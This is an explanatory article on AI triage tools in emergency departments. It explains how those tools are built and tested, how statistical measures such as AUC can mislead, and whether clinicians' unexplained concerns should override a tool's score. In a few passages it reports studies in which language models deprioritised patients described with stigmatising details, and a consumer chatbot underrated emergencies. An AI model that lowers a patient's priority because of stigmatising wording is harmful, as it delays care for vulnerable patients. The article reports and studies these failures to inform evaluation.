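# AI triage in emergency departments and the cases clinicians flag without being able to say why

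## How emergency departments rank patients, and what an unstated ground is

Triage is the sorting of arriving patients by how urgently they need care. It is necessary because patients often outnumber free beds, and the order in which they arrive has little to do with how long each can safely wait. A nurse usually makes the decision and assigns an acuity level, which in most systems runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Hospitals have begun to add artificial intelligence (AI) tools that estimate each patient's risk and recommend a level, which nurses and doctors can override by assigning a different one. An override may have an ordinary reason, such as a drug the patient mentioned late in the interview. Sometimes the clinician can give no reason beyond a sense that something is wrong. An unexplained concern is a judgment, made without a stated reason, that a patient is sicker than the findings show.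 The tool may have no data on what prompted the concern.

### A few minutes at the desk

Triage is short. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* compared two triage scales in 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, and triage took 2.38 minutes on average and never more than five.

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man walks in and reports a stomach ache and vomiting since last night's dinner. The nurse asks about his history and medicines. His heart rate is 92, he takes 18 breaths a minute, his oxygen saturation is 97%, and his blood pressure and temperature are normal. He rates his pain at 4 out of 10. The nurse types all this in. These entries, along with his earlier notes and test results, make up the record, the data that a tool can read. She also looks at him for most of the two-minute assessment, but enters little of what she sees.

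To turn the encounter into a level, a nurse in the United States will almost certainly use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which two emergency physicians conceived in 1998. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the current edition, 94% of US departments use it. The nurse works through four decision points in a fixed order:

- **A.** Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as a breathing tube or a blood transfusion? If so, the level is 1.
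- **B.** Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? Any of these gives level 2.
- **C.** How many kinds of resources will the patient need before doctors can decide where he goes next? Two or more kinds give level 3, one gives level 4, none gives level 5. Two different blood tests count as one resource, because both are laboratory work.
- **D.** Are the vital signs outside the limits? For an adult these are a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders and may raise the level.

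The man with the stomach ache does not need immediate lifesaving treatment. He will probably need blood tests and intravenous fluids, which count as two resources, and his vital signs are within the limits. He is therefore assigned level 3, unless the nurse assigns him level 2 at point B.

The algorithm leaves the most room for judgment at point B. The Emergency Nurses Association gives many examples of high-risk situations (a fever in a patient on chemotherapy, a possible ectopic pregnancy, chest pain that suggests a heart attack) but does not offer them as a complete list. Its definition is broad and covers any patient who could easily deteriorate or whose symptoms suggest a condition that needs prompt treatment. Even the numerical criteria need interpretation. A nurse must consider level 2 for a pain score of 7 or more, but need not assign it. Someone with an injured limb and a pain score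 of 10 can often wait with ice and painkillers, while someone with a kidney stone should not wait. For abdominal pain, the choice between levels 2 and 3 may depend on vital signs, age and history, so the man of 58 is close to the line between them.

Appearance is also an official part of the method. The association describes skin colour, temperature and moisture, effort of breathing and quality of pulse as the quickest evidence of instability, and sometimes all the evidence a nurse needs. Vital signs can mislead. Beta blockers, a common class of heart drug, slow a pulse that would otherwise race, and steroids can mute the body's response to infection. So a nurse who moves the man to level 2 because he looks ill may be overriding a tool, but she is still following the ESI, which the association calls a "summative clinical judgment".

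The figures the association cites suggest that nurses do not exercise that judgment especially well. They are accurate 59% of the time in assigning levels overall and about 43% of the time at point B. The 43% deserves some caution because it comes from a 2021 paper by Ivanov and colleagues on improving ESI assignments with machine learning, and two of its authors also contributed to the handbook.

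The main alternative to the ESI is the Manchester Triage System. Its triage decision sets how long a patient can wait for a doctor, whereas the ESI sets no waiting times. Van Wegen and colleagues compared the two systems and a Dutch standard in an observational study. According to *Comment on van wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025), they reported in-hospital mortality of 6.3% in Manchester's least urgent category and 0.8% in the ESI's, and suggested that the ESI is less likely to miss sick patients. Differences between the patients each system sorted could explain part of that gap.

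### Two kinds of error, and how often they happen

Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the case warranted, and overtriage means giving a more urgent one. Undertriage harms the patient directly, because treatment for a stroke or a blood infection, for example, starts late, which raises the risk of death and lasting harm. Overtriage mostly harms other people, because a patient who could have waited takes up a bed and a nurse's attention and adds to the crowding that keeps others in the waiting room. The overtriaged patient may also undergo unnecessary tests. Reducing one error tends to increase the other.

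*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of how often undertriage and overtriage happen. It examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses on the team agreed on a list of interventions that mark a patient as critically ill, then wrote rules for comparing the assigned level with what later happened. Under these rules, a level 3 patient who later needed a ventilator counts as undertriaged, and a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two kinds of resources counts as overtriaged.

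By this measure nurses gave the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, with overtriage in 28.9% and undertriage in 3.3%. The team judged about a quarter of the overtriage and a third of the undertriage to be clinically meaningful. That third amounts to some 58,000 visits in which a patient was much sicker than the level implied. These patients included people with septic shock at level 3 and people with strokes at level 4. Error rates also differed by race, sex and age, and the rate of undertriage varied threefold between hospitals.

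The critical drug most often involved in undertriage at level 3 was concentrated dextrose, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. About half of the patients who received it were taking insulin or a related diabetes drug. This information was already in the pharmacy data, so a tool could use the record to pick up some of what nurses miss.

These percentages depend heavily on the standard used to judge each level. Sax and colleagues used events that the nurse could not yet see, and they acknowledge that pain, distress and confusion are hard to capture from electronic data. Suppose the nurse moves the man of 58 up to level 2 on an unexplained concern, and he goes home after one set of blood tests. The study would count him as overtriaged, however ill he looked at the desk. The assigned level may also affect the events used to judge it, since a doctor may order more tests for a patient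 who arrives with an urgent label. The study covers version 4 of the ESI, which version 5 has since replaced.

Other standards give very different error rates. The study of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness judged the ESI only by whether the patient ended up in a critical care unit, and found it wrong 66.8% of the time, almost always through overtriage. Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, cite published rates from 14.5% to 33% and argue that the field has no agreed way to judge a triage decision. Outcomes such as death or intensive care leave out the patient with a kidney stone, who is in no danger but should not wait. Expert reviewers often know how the whole visit went, and they disagree with one another. Written test cases give the nurse selected facts that she would have to find herself in real triage. Sibilio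 and colleagues plan to have experts observe triage as it happens in seven Swiss departments from October 2026 to June 2027, with final results in 2029. Until a study of this kind has results, any claim that a nurse or a tool chose the "right" level should state who decided what was right, and from what information.

### Four measures

Research on triage relies on a handful of statistics, and it is easiest to learn them from one example. Sax and colleagues looked at how well levels 1 and 2 picked out the patients who needed a critical intervention, and found a sensitivity of 65.9% and a specificity of 83.4%. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients who are flagged. Specificity is the share of patients who are not sick who are left unflagged. Round these to 66% and 83%, and imagine 1,000 arrivals of whom 100 are critically ill. (That is far more than in real life. Only 1.3% of arrivals at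 the Californian hospitals went to intensive care.)

| | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (level 1 or 2) | 66 | 153 | 219 |
| Not flagged (levels 3 to 5) | 34 | 747 | 781 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The flag identifies 66 of the 100 critically ill patients and misses 34. It also flags 153 patients who are not critically ill. Fewer than a third of flagged patients are therefore critically ill, even though specificity is 83%, because patients who are not critically ill far outnumber those who are.

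The likelihood ratio puts sensitivity and specificity together. It is the factor by which a finding multiplies the odds of illness, and for a flag it equals the share of sick patients flagged divided by the share of other patients flagged:

66% ÷ 17% ≈ 3.9

Before the nurse assigns a level, the odds that a patient is critically ill are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. After a flag, the odds are 3.9 times higher, at 66 to 153, or about 1 to 2.3. If only 10 of the 1,000 arrivals were critically ill, the same flag would still multiply the odds by 3.9, but they would start at 1 to 99, so a flagged patient would have only about a 4% chance of being critically ill. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, so it provides no information.

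All of this assumes a yes-or-no flag, but many AI tools give a score instead. Researchers usually summarise a score with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three well patients score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The sick patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one sick and one well patient, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC means that the model ranks patients well in general, but it does not determine what score should separate patients who wait from those who do not.

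### Where an unexplained concern comes from

If the nurse raises the man with the stomach ache to level 2 and a colleague asks why, she might say that she doesn't like the look of him. Whatever prompted that remark is the unstated ground of her concern. It could be any of three quite different things.

The clinician may have noticed something she did not record, such as the patient's grey face. The screen had no field for his colour, and she did not add a note because other patients were waiting. If her colleague asked for her reason, she could give it, and anyone who looked at the patient could check.

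Or, after years at the desk, she may have recognised a pattern that she cannot put into words. Something about how he holds himself, or how long he takes to answer, resembles what she has seen in patients who later collapsed. Pressing her for a reason does not help in this case, and may lead her to give one that had nothing to do with her concern.

The remaining possibility is a bias, a reaction that carries no information about his illness. She is eleven hours into a shift and everyone looks ill to her, or she holds some prejudice about men like him. (Prejudice can just as easily remove a concern that ought to be there.)

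The grey skin and the wordless pattern are both private information: facts about the patient that the clinician perceives and the record does not contain. The bias is not private information, yet as far as the nurse can tell, she has the same experience in each case. The best description of that experience comes from family medicine. *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice* (Stolper, van Bokhoven and colleagues, 2009) reports on four group discussions with 28 Dutch general practitioners, who described a "sense of alarm": a feeling that something is wrong, without objective arguments for it, and with an urge to act. Many felt it in the gut or as a quickened heartbeat. It came when what they saw did not match what they expected, and the way a patient sat or spoke could trigger it. It often came before they had started to reason.

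When a feeling comes before reasoning, a clinician can't tell from the feeling alone what caused it. The same doctors told Stolper and colleagues that emotions such as aversion and old guilt interfere with the sense of alarm, and one said that it stops working altogether during anger at a patient. That doctor was aware of the anger, but tiredness and prejudice are easier to overlook. These were also family doctors, who relied on what they already knew about a patient, whereas a triage nurse usually doesn't know the patient.

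The outcome also doesn't establish where a particular concern came from. One of the Dutch doctors described a man with chest tightness that exertion did not bring on, no sweating, and no family history except a younger brother who had once had some heart complaints. The doctor distrusted the situation anyway, and the man turned out to be having a heart attack. The doctor added that it would not matter if the next four patients referred this way had nothing wrong with them. Accepting those false alarms may be sensible given the stakes, but a tired nurse who worries about everyone will also be right now and then, and will remember the times she was.

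Because bias prompts some concerns, a nurse's concern is weaker evidence that a patient is sick. Suppose, with invented figures, that real cues and patterns prompt a concern in 30% of sick patients and 3% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 10. Bias prompts one in a further 5% of both groups, a ratio of 1. Nurses then voice a concern about 35% of the sick and 8% of the rest, so the ratio for "I'm worried about him" is 35 ÷ 8, or about 4.4. A colleague who hears only those words has to apply the ratio of 4.4 to every concern, although it is 10 for those prompted by real cues and patterns and 1 for those prompted by bias. The nurse can do little better, because she cannot reliably tell which kind of concern she has.

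People who accept all of this still disagree about what a department should do when the score is low and the nurse is worried. Some think the patient should move up even if the nurse can't give a reason. Others think clinicians should rarely depart from the score, because they can't tell their good hunches from their bad ones. A third view is that the nurse should record the concern, as she does the heart rate, so that the tool can use it and the hospital can learn over time how useful it is.

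## How AI triage tools are built and tested

How much weight a low score deserves depends on how the tool produced it. Developers build triage tools in two main ways. They train a statistical model on past visits, or they give the triage note to a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, trained on vast amounts of text) and ask it for an acuity level.

### From past visits to a recommended level

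TriageGO uses a statistical model, developed from one that Levin and colleagues published in 2018, to estimate the chance that a patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or admission to hospital. Emergency departments already use such tools, and Xi (2026) summarises one study of the results in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI) led to improved*.

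Developers start with a large set of past visits. For each visit, they keep only what a nurse could have entered when the patient arrived, such as age, complaint, vital signs and medical history. Including a blood result from two hours later would make the predictions look far better, but the nurse won't have that result at triage. The developers then record what happened to each patient, and the software looks for combinations of inputs that went with each outcome. Developers test the finished model on visits they held back from training, because a model can memorise the cases it has already processed.

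One common method is the decision tree. The software searches past visits for the yes-or-no question that best separates patients who went to intensive care from those who did not, such as whether the heart rate was above 110. It then splits each of the two groups with another question, and repeats this until it has many small groups of similar patients. Suppose the 58-year-old man with the stomach ache falls into a group of 400 past patients, most of them middle-aged people with abdominal pain and normal vital signs, and 4 of the 400 went to intensive care. His estimated chance of going to intensive care is then 1%. A few unusual cases can greatly change a single tree, so developers often average the estimates from several hundred trees, each built from a different random sample of the visits.

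The model also estimates the probabilities of the other outcomes. It might give the man a 3% chance of emergency surgery and a 22% chance of admission. The tool then uses thresholds that people choose to turn the three probabilities into one level. Under the invented thresholds below, a patient gets the most urgent level for which at least one of his probabilities is high enough.

| Level | Critical care | Emergency surgery | Admission |
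|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% or more | 40% or more | not used |
| 2 | 4% or more | 8% or more | 55% or more |
| 3 | 1% or more | 2% or more | 15% or more |
| 4 | 0.2% or more | 0.5% or more | 3% or more |
| 5 | below all of these | below all of these | below all of these |

The man reaches none of the thresholds for level 2 and all of those for level 3, so the tool recommends level 3. If his heart rate had been 118 instead of 92, the tool would have grouped him with different past patients. It might then have estimated his chance of critical care at 5% and recommended level 2. His grey face doesn't affect the recommendation because none of the inputs describes it.

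The thresholds reflect a judgment about how to weigh missed critical cases against unnecessary urgent ones. A department could lower the critical care threshold for level 2 from 4% to 1%, and the man would move up. Everyone else with a 1% risk would move up too, and 99 in 100 of them would not need critical care. More data would make the probabilities more accurate, but the department would still have to decide how many unnecessary urgent cases to accept for each extra critical one it catches.

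The 1% is also an average over everyone whose record resembles his, including patients who looked well at the desk and others who looked dreadful. If a nurse's concern multiplied the odds of critical illness by 4.4, as in the invented figures of the previous section, his risk would rise from 1% to about 4.3%, just over the threshold for level 2. But the calculation only works if her concern adds something to what his age, complaint and vital signs already show. If she is worried because he is 58 and vomiting, the 1% already reflects those facts.

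The nurse sees the recommended level on her screen, perhaps with an explanation. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of 40 studies by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, found that clinicians regard technical charts as a burden and prefer a plain-language summary in the terms of their clinical guidelines. For the man with the stomach ache, the summary might list normal vital signs, moderate pain and no relevant history, all taken from the record. A nurse who wants level 2 because she doesn't like the look of him then sees three good reasons for level 3 and can give none for her own choice. Hong and colleagues also report that the tools' inability to take in non-verbal cues is a major barrier to clinicians' trust.

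### What a tool learns depends on its target

KATE, a tool that Ivanov and colleagues described in 2021, learns from acuity levels that experts assigned to past visits. It estimates what an expert would decide about a patient, whereas TriageGO estimates what will happen to the patient. According to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, KATE uses the intake form, the nurse's notes and, for returning patients, the electronic health record to produce an ESI level.

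The two targets can give the same patient different triage levels. Someone with a kidney stone has almost no chance of going to intensive care, so a tool that predicts only intensive care would leave him in the waiting room in severe pain. Experts move such patients up, so a tool that learned from experts probably would too.

Outcomes can also mislead because they depend on the treatment patients received. If a woman with a severe allergic reaction gets adrenaline within minutes and goes home that evening, the data show a visit without critical care. A model trained on many such visits could learn that severe allergic reactions are low risk, when the risk was low only because the staff acted fast. Developers can reduce this problem by counting lifesaving treatments as outcomes, as Sax and colleagues did when they judged nurses' decisions in California. Admission is an even less direct measure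 of illness. A frail man who lives alone may be admitted with an infection that a younger man would treat at home with tablets, so a model that predicts admission (like the one Mount Sinai compared with its nurses' forecasts) partly learns the hospital's admission practices.

Triage levels assigned by experts avoid these problems, but they include the experts' own mistakes. An expert labelling a past visit also relies on the record, so can't consider a grey face that nobody wrote down. Suppose a few patients with records like the man's went on to collapse. A model trained on outcomes would include those collapses in its risk estimate for the whole group, but couldn't identify which patients were in danger. A model trained on expert levels might not reflect the collapses, because an expert reading those records would have assigned level 3 to all of them.

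The record can also show things that the nurse misses. Ken Shanahan, who directs emergency nursing at UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts, told TechTarget that KATE can flag sickle cell disease in a patient who arrives with a fever and does not mention the disease. He also described a nurse who disagreed with KATE about a patient's severity about 20 minutes before the patient had a seizure. He said triage accuracy at the hospital rose from around 55% to between 65% and 70% after KATE was introduced. The hospital was also running other improvement projects, and the article does not report how the hospital decided which triage levels were accurate. If the standard came from KATE, the rise would show only that nurses had started to agree with it.

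### Language models that read the notes

A general-purpose language model needs no training on a hospital's past visits. The user enters the patient's details as text and asks for an ESI level. This is easy to do, and researchers have tested it many times, with very mixed results.

The largest recent comparison, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), used 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, from June 2024 to July 2025. The researchers turned each visit into a short English description of the patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness where recorded. They gave the descriptions to seven models with the same prompt and compared the answers with the ESI level that one of 25 emergency physicians had assigned at the time.

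DeepSeek agreed with the physician most often, in 59.4% of cases, and Grok least often, in 34.2%. The main measure was weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Disagreements are weighted by the square of their size, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. DeepSeek scored 0.467 and Gemini 2.5 scored 0.465, although Gemini matched the physician exactly in only 43.6% of cases, which can happen when most disagreements are small. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.402, and the fast version of GPT-5 scored lowest, at 0.176.

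On average, all seven models chose more urgent levels than the physicians. But when Nedos and colleagues asked the models to predict which patients would need admission, they erred in opposite directions. The fast version of GPT-5 identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted. Qwen identified about 79% of them, but its specificity was only about 57%. A hospital that switched from this version of GPT-5 to Qwen would go from missing most of these patients to getting many false alarms.

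The models were also much better at recognising which part of the body was affected than at judging how urgent the problem was. Claude Sonnet 4 was good at sending patients to the eye clinic but poor at picking out those for the shock room, where the most unstable patients go. Nedos and colleagues suggest that such decisions depend on abnormal vital signs and "elements of clinical gestalt" (the overall impression a patient makes), and that the records often lacked these cues.

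That explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. The physicians examined the patients, while the models received only text. If a physician chose a higher triage level because a patient's face was grey, the study would count a lower level from any model as an error. Nobody followed up the patients to check whether the physicians were right. The study therefore measures agreement with physicians, and a model could disagree with them because its judgment was worse or, occasionally, better. The models were general-purpose systems from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

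A study from Hong Kong reports much closer agreement. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, built a system that looks things up before it answers. Given the man with the stomach ache, it would work through five steps:

1. It shortens the triage note to a standard summary.
2. It picks up to two relevant sections of the Hong Kong triage guidelines, perhaps the one on abdominal pain, and gives preference to life-threatening conditions.
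3. It predicts which specialty will treat him, probably surgery.
4. It searches 3,000 earlier visits for patients of a similar age, in the same specialty, whose summaries resemble his.
5. It derives one provisional level from the general definitions, one from the guideline sections and one from the earlier cases, then settles on a final level and writes out its reasons.

The whole process takes about a minute. That is fast for this kind of software, but it takes up a large part of a triage assessment, which may last little more than two minutes.

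Wong and Wong tested the system on 236 visits from 2023. Two senior nurses had independently assigned each visit a triage level, and a third had settled their disagreements. The system matched the nurses' final level in 80.2% of cases (weighted kappa 0.902), compared with 54.2% (kappa 0.801) for the same language model without the look-up steps. The look-up steps mainly reduced overtriage, from 68 patients to 30. Undertriage was rare in both versions (4 patients and 3).

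The underlying model was DeepSeek-V3, which is closely related to the DeepSeek version in the Greek study. Even without the look-up steps, it reached a kappa of 0.80 in Hong Kong, compared with 0.47 for the Greek study's model in Thessaloniki. Part of the gap may come from the sample, because Wong and Wong included extra patients from the rarest levels, and a wider spread of levels tends to raise kappa. The Hong Kong notes may also have been more complete. But the senior nurses in Hong Kong read the same triage information as the model and never met the patients, so details visible only at the bedside could not cause disagreements.

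Wong and Wong also checked the levels against what later happened to 226 of the patients. They classed 130 as having had a serious course. The system had given 124 of those an urgent level, and the nurses who originally triaged them had given one to 117. Specificity was about the same for both. The nurses had seen the patients and still missed more serious cases than the system did, which is some evidence that seeing the patient doesn't give nurses a decisive advantage. But the difference is only seven patients at one hospital, and the definition of a serious course was broad enough to cover more than half the sample. Wong and Wong were also testing their own system.

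### Pairs of patients and one added detail

Another way to test a language model is to describe two patients and ask which should go first. Williams and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco did this in 2024 with 10,000 pairs of visits, as HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) reported. The two patients in each pair had different ESI levels, and the model picked the one with the more urgent level in 89% of pairs, according to Healthcare Dive. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) objects that the notes in an earlier paired test were written after triage, when staff knew more than a triage nurse would. This design also treats the nurse's level as correct, so it can't show whether a model would catch a patient the nurse had underrated.

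Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas avoided that second problem by using patients' outcomes to determine the right answer. From the records of two academic emergency departments, one in California and one in Massachusetts, they paired patients who had similar severity levels on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), three open-source language models all picked the patient who later got worse at rates well above chance. Their records evidently contained warning signs that the initial severity level did not reflect.

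The researchers then added one detail to the description of the patient who would deteriorate. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports the main results from 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. The two worst results came from describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department, which switched the choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and from adding a history of psychiatric emergencies, which did so in up to 9.5%. The effect varied widely between models. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

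Stigmatising wording worsened results more than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some of that difference may reflect content rather than tone. One comparison set "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" against "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Those phrases describe different medical situations, and a doctor would want to know which was true. But the second patient has, if anything, more reason for urgent attention, so a model that lowers her priority is making a mistake whatever the cause.

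Bias, one possible source of a nurse's unexplained concern, can also affect an AI triage tool, because clinicians write much of the record. A nurse who is tired of a regular visitor may note how often he comes in. If a language model gives him a lower priority as a result, it passes on her reaction without the tone of voice that might have led a colleague to discount it. Alexander adds that the experiment compared pairs of patients and did not involve a live system or a full waiting room. It shows that the fault exists in these models, but not how often it would change the order in which real patients are seen.

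### Diagnosis and advice are different tasks

Some of the most widely reported results about AI in emergency medicine concern diagnosis rather than triage. In 2026 researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model the written details of emergency patients and asked it to diagnose them. With the information available at triage, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the better of two physicians. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) also quotes the chief executive of a medical AI company as saying that it borders on malpractice for doctors not to seek a second opinion from such models.

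Getting the diagnosis right is different from getting the acuity level right. If a model mistakes a perforated ulcer for an inflamed pancreas, the patient still needs a doctor quickly. A correct diagnosis of pneumonia can leave the urgency open, because one patient goes home with antibiotics and another goes to intensive care. The physicians in the study also worked from text, so they couldn't use anything they might have noticed in the room. The study is good evidence that a language model can reason well from a written case, but it doesn't test whether a nurse who is looking at the patient should defer to one.

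Tests of chatbots that advise the public at home are even less like emergency department triage, but one dispute about them applies to triage studies too. Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai gave ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions. According to NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks*, it underrated 52% of the emergencies and in some dangerous cases advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* that the test caused the failures, because it made the chatbot choose one of four letters and barred it from asking questions, which is not how people use it. Triage nurses routinely ask questions, so a model that must answer at once from a finished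 note does only the last part of their job.

### Why a good AUC doesn't make a threshold safe

Ashour and El-Banna (October 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage, but could combine only four for their main result, how well the models predict critical care or deterioration in adults. The pooled AUC was 0.874, so the models would rank a patient who deteriorated above one who did not about 87% of the time. The four results differed by much more than chance would explain, and Ashour and El-Banna estimate that a new study could plausibly find an AUC anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI models' AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than the alternative's.

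These are good figures, but two tools with the same AUC can differ completely in whom they miss. Take the earlier example of 1,000 arrivals, of whom 100 are critically ill, and imagine two tools that each have an AUC of 0.87:

- **Tool A** scores 87 of the 100 critically ill patients above everyone else, and the other 13 below everyone else.
- **Tool B** scores every critically ill patient above 87% of the other patients and below the remaining 13%.

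The department can set tool B's threshold to flag all 100 critically ill patients, but this also produces 117 false alarms. Tool A can flag 87 of them with no false alarms, but it would have to flag everyone in the waiting room to catch the other 13. Real tools fall between these two. The 13 patients at the bottom of tool A's list could be people whose illness doesn't show in the record, and the only warning for them might be a nurse who is worried and can't say why. The AUC doesn't show whether such a group exists.

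The probabilities themselves also have to be accurate, a property researchers call calibration. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that was accurate elsewhere, but for its own patients every probability is half the true risk. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC does too. But a patient with a true risk of 6% now gets a score of 3%, falls below the 4% threshold in the invented table and waits at level 3. Ashour and El-Banna found that studies often report calibration poorly, and that many had not properly tested their models at other hospitals.

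Ashour and El-Banna's review estimates that, at a given threshold and under the assumptions they chose, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses in every 10,000 visits and wrongly move up 45 to 120 more patients. If the low figures go together and the high figures go together, that is three or four more false escalations for each additional critical case caught. For comparison, Sax and colleagues found clinically meaningful undertriage in about 110 of every 10,000 visits in California, and overtriage of any kind in about 2,890. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but most departments would probably accept the trade on these numbers. However, the estimates come from a model rather than from counts in a real department, and the review concludes that the evidence does not yet show better outcomes for patients or support routine use.

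### Who decides which level was right

Experts often disagree about the correct triage level even when they have the same information. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, 2026) reports that three senior emergency physicians each assigned a level to 657 patients in Lille, France. They read the full transcript of the nurse's conversation with each patient and the patient's vital signs, but did not know what happened to the patient afterward. They disagreed about 155 patients (23.6%) and settled those cases by discussion and a vote.

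The best model in the same study matched the physicians' final level in 90% of cases. But Lansiaux also reports perfect accuracy on the 80% of visits used to train the model and only about 50% on the 20% held back for testing. Weighted by those shares, the two results average 90%, so the overall figure may largely reflect cases the model had memorised. The study's 657 patients also made up less than 1% of the department's visits, because only a handful of nurses volunteered to record their conversations.

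The studies differ in who set the standard, and in whether that person ever saw the patient:

| Study | What counted as correct | Did the judge see the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Nedos and colleagues | The level a physician assigned at triage | Yes |
| Wong and Wong | The agreed level of senior nurses | No, they read the triage information |
| Lansiaux | The agreed level of three physicians | No, they read a transcript and vital signs |
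| UT Southwestern | Which of two patients later deteriorated | No one judged |

None of these standards works well when the nurse is worried but the record looks normal. Experts who judge from the record will tend to agree with the tool, because they lack the same information it does. If the standard is the triage level a clinician assigned on the spot, the clinician is right by definition. The patient's later course is a more independent standard, but if prompt treatment prevented a collapse, a justified concern can look like a false alarm.

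The Swiss project planned by Sibilio and colleagues should come closer, because its experts will be at the triage desk. They must have at least five years of triage experience, and will record the level they think correct and the reasons for any error they see. They will first train together on practice cases so that they apply the same criteria. The researchers estimate that they need at least 2,152 patients, assuming that 20% of arrivals are undertriaged. Sax and colleagues put that figure at 3.3%, and the gap shows how unsettled the definition of undertriage still is. In a later phase, the team will use triage data to build its own AI tool.

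An expert beside the desk can see that the man with the stomach ache is grey. If she also feels uneasy about him and can't explain why, two clinicians will have the same hunch, which could come from a real cue or a shared prejudice. The researchers will record patients' deaths, admissions and intensive care over 30 days. These outcomes should help to distinguish real cues from prejudice across many patients, though seldom for any one of them.

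## The view that a clinician's unexplained concern should prevail

People who hold this view would move the man with the stomach ache to level 2 because the nurse is worried about him, without making her explain why. They accept that nurses are often wrong and that the tool may work well. But they think that people know a great deal they can't put into words, and that a department that acts only on stated reasons wastes that knowledge.

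### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone uses successfully without being able to state it. One of Polanyi's examples was recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but few could describe the friend well enough for a stranger to do the same. The recognition still depends on definite features, such as the shape of the friend's nose and jaw, even if the person can't describe them.

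Patricia Benner brought a similar idea into nursing. In *From Novice to Expert* (1984) she described five stages of skill. A novice follows rules, such as calling a doctor when the heart rate passes a limit, while an expert grasps the whole situation and may act before working through any rules. Benner and her colleague Christine Tanner later defined intuition as "understanding without rationale". According to *Navigating complexity of child abuse through intuition and evidence-based guidelines*, they thought people had wrongly ranked intuition below numbers and technology, partly because it seemed too feminine and mysterious.

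*From beginner to expert*, a 1992 study of critical care nurses based on group interviews and bedside observation, concluded that nurses at different levels of skill "literally live in different clinical worlds", because they notice different things and respond to different prompts. If that is right, a new nurse and an experienced one could enter identical vital signs for the man with the stomach ache, and only the experienced nurse would see that he shouldn't wait. Triage nurses describe a similar change in themselves. *Assessments Under Pressure* (Gorick, McGee and Smith, 2025), based on interviews with 11 of them from across the United Kingdom, found that their decisions became less structured and more intuitive with experience.

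Nurses often describe the feeling as a mismatch between the patient and the readings. Södersved Källestedt, Asp and colleagues interviewed 29 nurses, managers and teachers in central Sweden for *When caring becomes an art* (2022). One nurse with only about a year's experience told them about a woman who wanted to walk to the toilet. The woman answered when spoken to, but her eyes fluttered and the nurse felt that she was not really present. The nurse asked her to sit down again, and the woman fainted as soon as she sat. Few triage forms have a field for recording fluttering eyes. Because the nurse was so new, her story is better evidence that such signs exist than that only experts can see them.

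Currents' *When the Algorithm (And Education) Aren’t Enough* gives an example from neurological intensive care. A patient with bleeding around the brain may start to answer more slowly while their vital signs and standard coma score stay the same. The delay could be an early sign of swelling or a failing blood supply.

Dutch family doctors have described a "sense of alarm" about some patients. One told Stolper and colleagues that he or she referred patients if either the findings or the gut feeling was worrying, even if the other was reassuring. The feeling could prompt a referral but never prevent one, and people who want a clinician's concern to prevail at triage usually want the same one-way rule. The alarm also led many of the doctors to look for objective reasons, and they sometimes reached a diagnosis that way. Hospital specialists gave comparable accounts in a first exploratory study,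 according to *Patients’ gut feelings seem useful in primary care professionals’ decision making*.

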